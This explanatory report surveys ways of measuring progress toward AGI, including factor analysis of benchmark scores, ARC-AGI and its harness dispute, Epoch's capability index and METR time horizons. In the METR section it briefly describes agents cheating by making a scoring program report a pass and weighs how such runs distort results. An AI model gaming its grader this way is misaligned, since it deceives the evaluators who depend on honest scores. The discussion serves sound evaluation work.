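Factor analysis of human test scores shows how people differ from one another, but not whether AI models differ in the same ways or whether a test measures the same thing in both. A person who does well in history exams would usually be suspicious of a question about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge but zero for avoiding made-up statements. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as an open question that evidence from human test-takers cannot answer.

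One way to investigate is to check which test scores rise and fall together across AI models. The top layer of the CHC model appears to carry over, at least statistically. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 90 percent of the variation in their scores, compared with the 40 to 60 percent typical of people. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, but the factor still explained 77 percent after Krakauer removed the trend over time. In larger samples, one factor explained 75 percent across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and about 66 percent across 591 models in a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

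Models can show a strong general factor and still have uneven abilities. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in memory. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation, yet every model is good at mathematics and very poor at memory.

The general factor also doesn't have to resemble human intelligence. As Krakauer notes, AI companies train their models on much the same internet text and tune them for the same well-known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together. Model size is another possible cause. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks from human cognitive research and found that the main factor correlated strongly (about 0.8) with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they found "achievement" rather than intelligence,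 because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill with new problems.

The middle layer matters more here because the ten domains come from it, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Ilić and Gignac expected separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found only two, one that affected every benchmark and one that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. In *CogBattery*, grouping the tasks as psychologists do did not reliably explain the models' scores any better. Working-memory tasks, for example, correlated at 0.32 in a sample of 345 people but only 0.08 in the models.

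This doesn't prove that machines lack the human structure, because the overall difference between people and models in *CogBattery* was uncertain enough that it could be zero. The structure of models' abilities may also be changing. Krakauer found that the general factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among those from late 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, too few to support a conclusion.

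Burnell and colleagues defend the use of human categories, but they don't claim that their ten faculties are the true structure of machine intelligence. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and they point out that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world by laser. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) offers some evidence that human categories are also useful for analyzing a model's internals. It identifies the parameters that matter most for each of ten CHC-based abilities, then disables them to find out which abilities a benchmark relies on. The results were similar across three models. But the researchers chose the ten abilities in advance, so the results don't show that a different ten would have worked less well.

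Another approach derives the dimensions from the models' own scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) does this with factor analysis, treating the resemblance to human testing as purely mathematical. But the dimensions then depend on which models and benchmarks are included. Krakauer found clearer signs of a second factor after adding a harder science benchmark. Factor analysis would also miss an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero for memory storage, their scores don't vary, so the analysis cannot identify storage as a dimension, although a list of human abilities would still include it.

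The best reason to keep using human categories is that, if AGI means matching people, a tester has to check the things people can do, whether or not those abilities go together in machines. But researchers can't yet use a machine's scores in these categories to predict how it will do on tasks outside the test. When a psychologist concludes from a few short tests that someone has a poor working memory, long experience with other people helps the psychologist predict what that person will find difficult. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, and one with little social understanding to struggle with complicated social interactions, but they say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links for machines.

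## Should general intelligence be measured by how efficiently a system learns?

A system can do well on a test because it learns quickly or because its developers trained it on a huge number of similar questions, and you can't tell which from the score alone. So some researchers define intelligence by how well a system handles unfamiliar situations. Two of them published a formula for this in 2007, but it can't be calculated. Another began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests in 2019, and an AI system came close to a perfect score on the third version within six months of its release.

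### A formula for universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", based on what psychologists' definitions have in common. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one, but if the coins were biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change the guess.

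Their measure adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer program could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can describe, as long as the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
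- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 3, 4 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001, while a generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.094. Legg and Hutter likewise give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low rating because chess is one fairly complex environment and the machine is useless in the others.

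Nobody can calculate Υ, because there is no general method for finding K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does the job requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those run without any sign of whether they will ever finish. Υ also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were defining intelligence, not designing a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on a version that a computer could run. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions another practical, related measure by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of different speeds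 and abilities.

The weights are the most questionable part of the formula. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. The "right" answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another problem for AGI is that the measure isn't tied to human ability. Legg and Hutter admit that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and that people might not score especially high compared with some learning programs. Because an ordinary program might outscore a person, the measure can't be used to tell when machines have caught up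 with people.

### Buying skill

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov. In the 1970s, many people thought chess required the whole range of rational thought. Humans do use it to play chess, but engineers found a way to win without any of it, and the result taught them little about intelligence. Chollet concluded that a system's skill at a known task is poor evidence of general ability, because developers have two ways to give a system skill without general ability.

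Developers can make a system good at a task by building in the answers, as the programmer of a simple chatbot does by writing a reply to each question, but then the intelligence belongs to the programmer. They can also supply more and more training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that finds the most similar situation it has seen and repeats the action that worked there. Given unlimited examples, this table could master any video game while having almost no ability to deal with anything new. His real example was OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

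Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system already knew (its *priors*), how much practice it had (its *experience*) and how much the tasks differ from its past experience (their *generalisation difficulty*). For example, someone who reaches a given level of Finnish in one year seems to be a more efficient learner than someone who takes five, unless the faster learner already spoke Estonian, a closely related language.

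Chollet would object to parts of the score that Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed. For example, it gives points for reading and writing, which he considers products of learning that an efficient learner could pick up when necessary. A complaint about his own definition is that it leaves out too much. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, presents efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but suggests that we mean more than that by the word.

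Whether skill or learning efficiency is the more useful measure depends on what one wants to know. An employer with a fixed task needs skill, and doesn't care how much data the developer used to achieve it. Chollet agrees that measuring skill is reasonable when the task is all one wants. Learning efficiency matters when the work keeps changing, or when nobody has collected data for it.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

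Chollet's paper introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules need only ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier tasks shouldn't help.

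The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes their history. The second version, from March 2025, kept the format but used rules with several steps. People took about 30 seconds per task in the first version and about 300 in the second.

The foundation tested the second version on more than 400 people without special training to make sure that each task could be solved by at least some people, though not necessarily by a typical person. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, asks why the human baseline was so low. It also notes that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 a task, which was less than the foundation had paid its human testers.

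| | Released | Best contest entries | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020); 53.5% (2024) | OpenAI's o3 made the breakthrough in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025); 91.25% (December 2026) | 52.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 72.56% (December 2026) | 0.50% (March 2026); 30.16% (July); 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September) |

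The December results are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest entries have to run offline within a limited computing budget, so they usually reach a given score later than the big companies' models. Even so, the second version lasted less than two years, compared with about five for the first.

Some of this progress may have come about in the way Chollet described. The winning entry of 2020 tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Later, a company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, referring to green and magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and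 didn't mention ARC. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on it.

The first two versions also measured only right answers, not efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems of similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

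ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting, then use what it has learned on later, harder levels. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. It deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, and it uses 55 of them, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

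For the human baseline, the foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen, with one attempt at each. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that every game met this threshold. In the records published with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games, which are the easier ones, in 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent). All 10 players finished one of these games, and 2 of 14 finished another.

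The score depends on the number of moves. For each level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes the players who completed it, ranks them by how few moves they needed and uses the middle one as the baseline (the third of four or five). The system's level score is the baseline divided by its own number of moves, squared. Later levels count for more, with a weight equal to the level's number. A hypothetical game with five levels might go like this:

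| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0.00 |
| **Total weight: 15** | | | | **4.81** |

The game score is 4.81/15, or 32 percent, although the system finished four of the five levels. The rule also limits the credit for playing faster than people, and a system that finishes only the first four levels can get at most 10/15, or 67 percent. The total score is the average over all the games. The Decoder points out that these scores aren't comparable with those from the first two versions.

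At launch the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. (This figure uses the median player as the baseline. The foundation originally used the second-best player but changed this in April.) momom2, a forum user, complained that the foundation had designed the metric to make people look good and machines look bad, by taking the baseline only from people who succeeded and then squaring the machine's shortfall. This is a fair criticism of the headline "humans 100%, AI below 1%". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. But squaring can't explain most of the gap, because without it a score of 0.50 percent could have been at most about 7 percent.

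### The dispute over the harness

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which puzzled its developers because the model had beaten much longer video games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records (which it calls *compaction*) instead of losing the oldest parts, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

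At launch, the foundation justified its bare harness by arguing that a real AGI wouldn't need special help with a new task, and that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. A harness that Duke University researchers built after studying three of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. High scores on the public games are even weaker evidence of general intelligence, since the foundation released a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5, against an official 30.16 percent, but the company is reporting on its own product.

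OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, are general features of its products and contain no advice about the games. ARC Prize now publishes results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

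| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats it as suspicious that an early draft of the announcement gave a score of 98.6 percent and the final version gave 99.9 percent. OpenAI probably switched from the result at maximum effort to the result at high effort, which was slightly better. Choosing the best of several runs makes a model look better than it is, but it makes little difference here because every run with the adapter scored above 96 percent.

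TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* raises the stronger objection that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, as many reports did, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Both points are right, but the title overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3 percent with similar settings, on easier games, so most of the gap between that score and Astra's must come from the model.

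The 62.7 percent score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all get the same interface. It also shows how well Astra does when it must decide for itself what to write down. The 99.9 percent score shows what the system can do with the memory its developer gave it. That score seems better for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember their own thoughts between moves.

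### Does Astra learn as efficiently as a person?

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised the foundation, which had expected that machines might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people.

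The rule counts moves but not computation, so a system can consider thousands of plans before each move without lowering its score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists this among the features of the test, and argues that success depends on perceiving the grid, not on planning. The foundation had concluded the opposite about perception from Opus 4.6's success with the Duke harness. Spending gives a rough idea of how much computation is involved. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

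Chollet's definition also requires accounting for priors and experience, which the foundation can't measure for a commercial model. It doesn't know how many similar games Astra played in training. Making the private games unlike the public ones reduces any advantage from such training but doesn't remove it. People also bring priors, and some have played video games for years. The 99.9 percent therefore supports only the conclusion that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind in fewer moves than most people, given whatever it learned before.

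### Is the target moving?

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Some technology executives said in September that AGI had arrived or was arriving with Astra, but the foundation declined to call Astra AGI. It said the games, unlike the real world, are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals. When it launched the games, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

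In April, however, it had presented the gap between people and machines on these games as proof that AGI did not yet exist. Counting failure as evidence while discounting success is sound, and *Levels of AGI* uses the same logic. Things that people can do and a machine can't are enough to rule out AGI, but however many tasks a machine succeeds at, other skills remain untested. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence.

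The drawback of this approach is that the series can never confirm that AGI has arrived. The foundation calls the gap it measures a "moving target" by definition, and each time machines close it, a new version opens another. The foundation's defence is that each version removes a way of passing without learning. Harder rules made brute-force search less effective in the second version, and private games unlike the public ones made it harder to train for the third. This is a good defence of those changes, especially after the Gemini result. It applies less well to the third version's other new requirements, exploring and working out the goal, because these are additional abilities, though ordinary people have them.

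The defence would be much weaker for the tests the foundation is considering next. These would cover open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Few of the people who played its games in San Francisco could do either, so a machine that failed such a test might still be able to learn everything they can.

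## What do capability indexes and task time horizons show?

ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice since 2019, and many other benchmarks stop being useful even sooner. This makes long-run progress hard to follow, because nobody can directly compare scores on different tests from 2023 and 2026. Researchers have built two measures to address this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one index. METR estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Both measures have risen quickly since 2024, but neither defines a level that counts as AGI, so anyone who uses them to predict when AGI will arrive has to choose that level themselves.

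### How benchmarks fail

The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why it is hard to stop a benchmark from saturating. A test with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty distinguishes well only between systems near that level. Spreading the questions over a wider range of difficulty delays saturation, but then only a few questions are close to any one system's level, so the results are noisy.

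One example is Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It launched in July 2025 with 50 original problems, of which the best system solved about 5 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

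The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with in November 2025 and found two faulty items in January 2026. On one, the grader had marked correct answers from five model versions as wrong, and on the other, the problem contained a mistake. A larger review found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June Epoch AI issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. Correcting these errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made 42 percent of the original Tier 4 unanswerable, a score of 5 percent on the full test would have been only about 9 percent on the answerable problems.

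*Contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is harder to rule out. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set, with solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20 as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it didn't, the opposite of what contamination would produce, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Cybersecurity tests give more reason for suspicion. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the consultancy blog noze, the model's score fell from 100 to 39 percent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, though the new version may also be harder.

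SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, had both faulty tests and contamination. For each problem, a model changes the code and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the "verified" set in 2024, published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a model could improve its score by remembering an answer that a good programmer could not guess. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every solution written without having seen the answer, a programmer working that way could score at most 84 percent. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

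### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Suppose one student takes an easy exam and another takes a hard one. Their marks aren't comparable, but if a third student takes both exams, that student's marks show how much harder the second one is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to AI. Their method, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. It resembles *item response theory*, which test designers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together, but it uses whole benchmark scores instead of answers to single questions. The equation is

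score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.
- α_b is the slope, which is high if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5's capability as 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, 4 × (2.65 − 2) = 2.6 and σ(2.6) = 0.93, so GPT-5's expected score is 93 percent. In test theory, 0.93 would be the probability of answering one question correctly.

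| Model | Capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |
| Hypothetical successor | 3.50 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easier benchmark separates GPT-4 from o1 but can hardly separate GPT-5 from its successor, while the harder one does the reverse. Scores from models tested on both can be used to put the two benchmarks on a common scale.

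Fitting the equation means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the fit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also fixed its slope, which sets the size of the units. The public index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and its scale uses larger numbers.

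On the public scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimates of 14 to 15 for the period since 2024. Progress was slower before then. Ho and colleagues, using their own units, found a rise of 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, but METR's time horizons show a similar change at about the same time.

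Whether a second acceleration has begun depends on which models one counts. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data, which included test scores for three models better than any the public had seen. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). Zvi accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models' scores are stronger evidence of what is happening at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's reasoning about the cause.

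The index is better for ranking models than for saying how much better one is than another, because a point on it is not a percentage of human ability or a fixed amount of usefulness. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts AI measures with a thermometer, on which one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI capability has units like that. For example, *General capability* points out that on a benchmark of scientific breakthroughs, the first success would change the world, and raising the success rate after that would matter much less.

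The size of a step also depends on Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Like an average score, the index hides uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than expected from their index scores on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

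### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's unit is easier to understand, which may be why its chart has become, in the words of The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a "discourse-dominating obsession" among researchers and Wall Street investors. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works now:

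1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Reviewers then look for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
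4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes them much sooner. The people timed are new to each task, as a freelancer or new employee would be, so someone who already knew the code could be much faster.

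One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. A k of about 0.6 fits both.

| Length of task | Chance of success |
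|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The 80 percent horizon is so short because the chance of success rises slowly as tasks get shorter. Cutting a task from 12 hours to 3 raises it by only 20 percentage points, so reaching 80 percent requires a task about ten times shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

Accumulating mistakes explain part of this. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models an agent as having a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its 80 percent horizon would then be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6. The remaining gap arises because tasks that take people equally long aren't equally hard for a machine. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,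 and had mixed results on the rest. Somewhat shorter tasks would still include some that a machine always fails.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that 50 percent is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with these systems. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can be trusted with 12 hours of work. METR's defence is that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. On the curve above, Opus 4.6's 99 percent horizon would be about 20 seconds, but METR has no good evidence for that end of the curve.

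### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50 percent time horizons of models up to Opus 4.6. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 but gave only a lower limit for its horizon. In November, METR published a new study with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts Astra's horizon at about a working week.

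| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 40 hours |

The last three dates are, in order, those of a release, an addition to METR's chart, and a report. The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Lee explains that to find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours on that task suite is unreliable, which is why the result for Mythos has no upper bound.

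Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent might, for example, find the program that scores it and make that program report a pass. In June METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored such runs, and said the figures weren't robust. Suppose that in ten attempts at 12-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the tester drops those runs, and 70 percent if they count as successes. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, those rates correspond to horizons of about 3, 12 and 50 hours.

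The doubling time depends mostly on which years one includes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20 percent. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 percent horizon doubles every 4.2 months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months as the latest figure.

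| Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 131 days | 7 times |
| 4.2 months | 7 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 89 days | 17 times |

METR's logarithmic chart also shows every tenfold increase in time horizon as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By that account, some of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was relatively easy to achieve, and the growth since then is more impressive than the multiples suggest.

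Critics also question METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based them on a very small and biased sample of its peers. If every figure were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. It would change only if the proportional error differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because longer tasks are harder to time.

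Witkin's other, more serious objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and they don't involve dealing with other people. The November study therefore added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

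Results from everyday research are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. The comparison is rough because the human times are OpenAI's estimates. Still, a 50 percent horizon of around two to four hours is far below a working week, and it fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's chart is better evidence about well-specified software work than about research as a whole.

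### Where would AGI be on these scales?

No score on the index marks human level, because Ho and colleagues fitted it only to AI models. Epoch AI could add people as test-takers, but it would have to decide which people. A typical adult would solve almost no FrontierMath problems, and a professional mathematician might fail the coding tests.

Time horizons are already measured in human hours, so it is easy to choose a round number and call it AGI. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses thresholds of a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), and describes its dates as extrapolations, not as forecasts of when AI will replace software products. The dates depend heavily on the threshold, the success rate and the doubling time. The table starts from a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and assumes that the 80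 percent horizon is a tenth as long, as it was for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate and doubling time | Time to reach a month | Time to reach a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 50%, 7 months | 14 months | 40 months |
| 80%, 3.6 months | 19 months | 32 months |
| 80%, 7 months | 38 months | 63 months |

From the same starting point, the wait ranges from seven months to more than five years.

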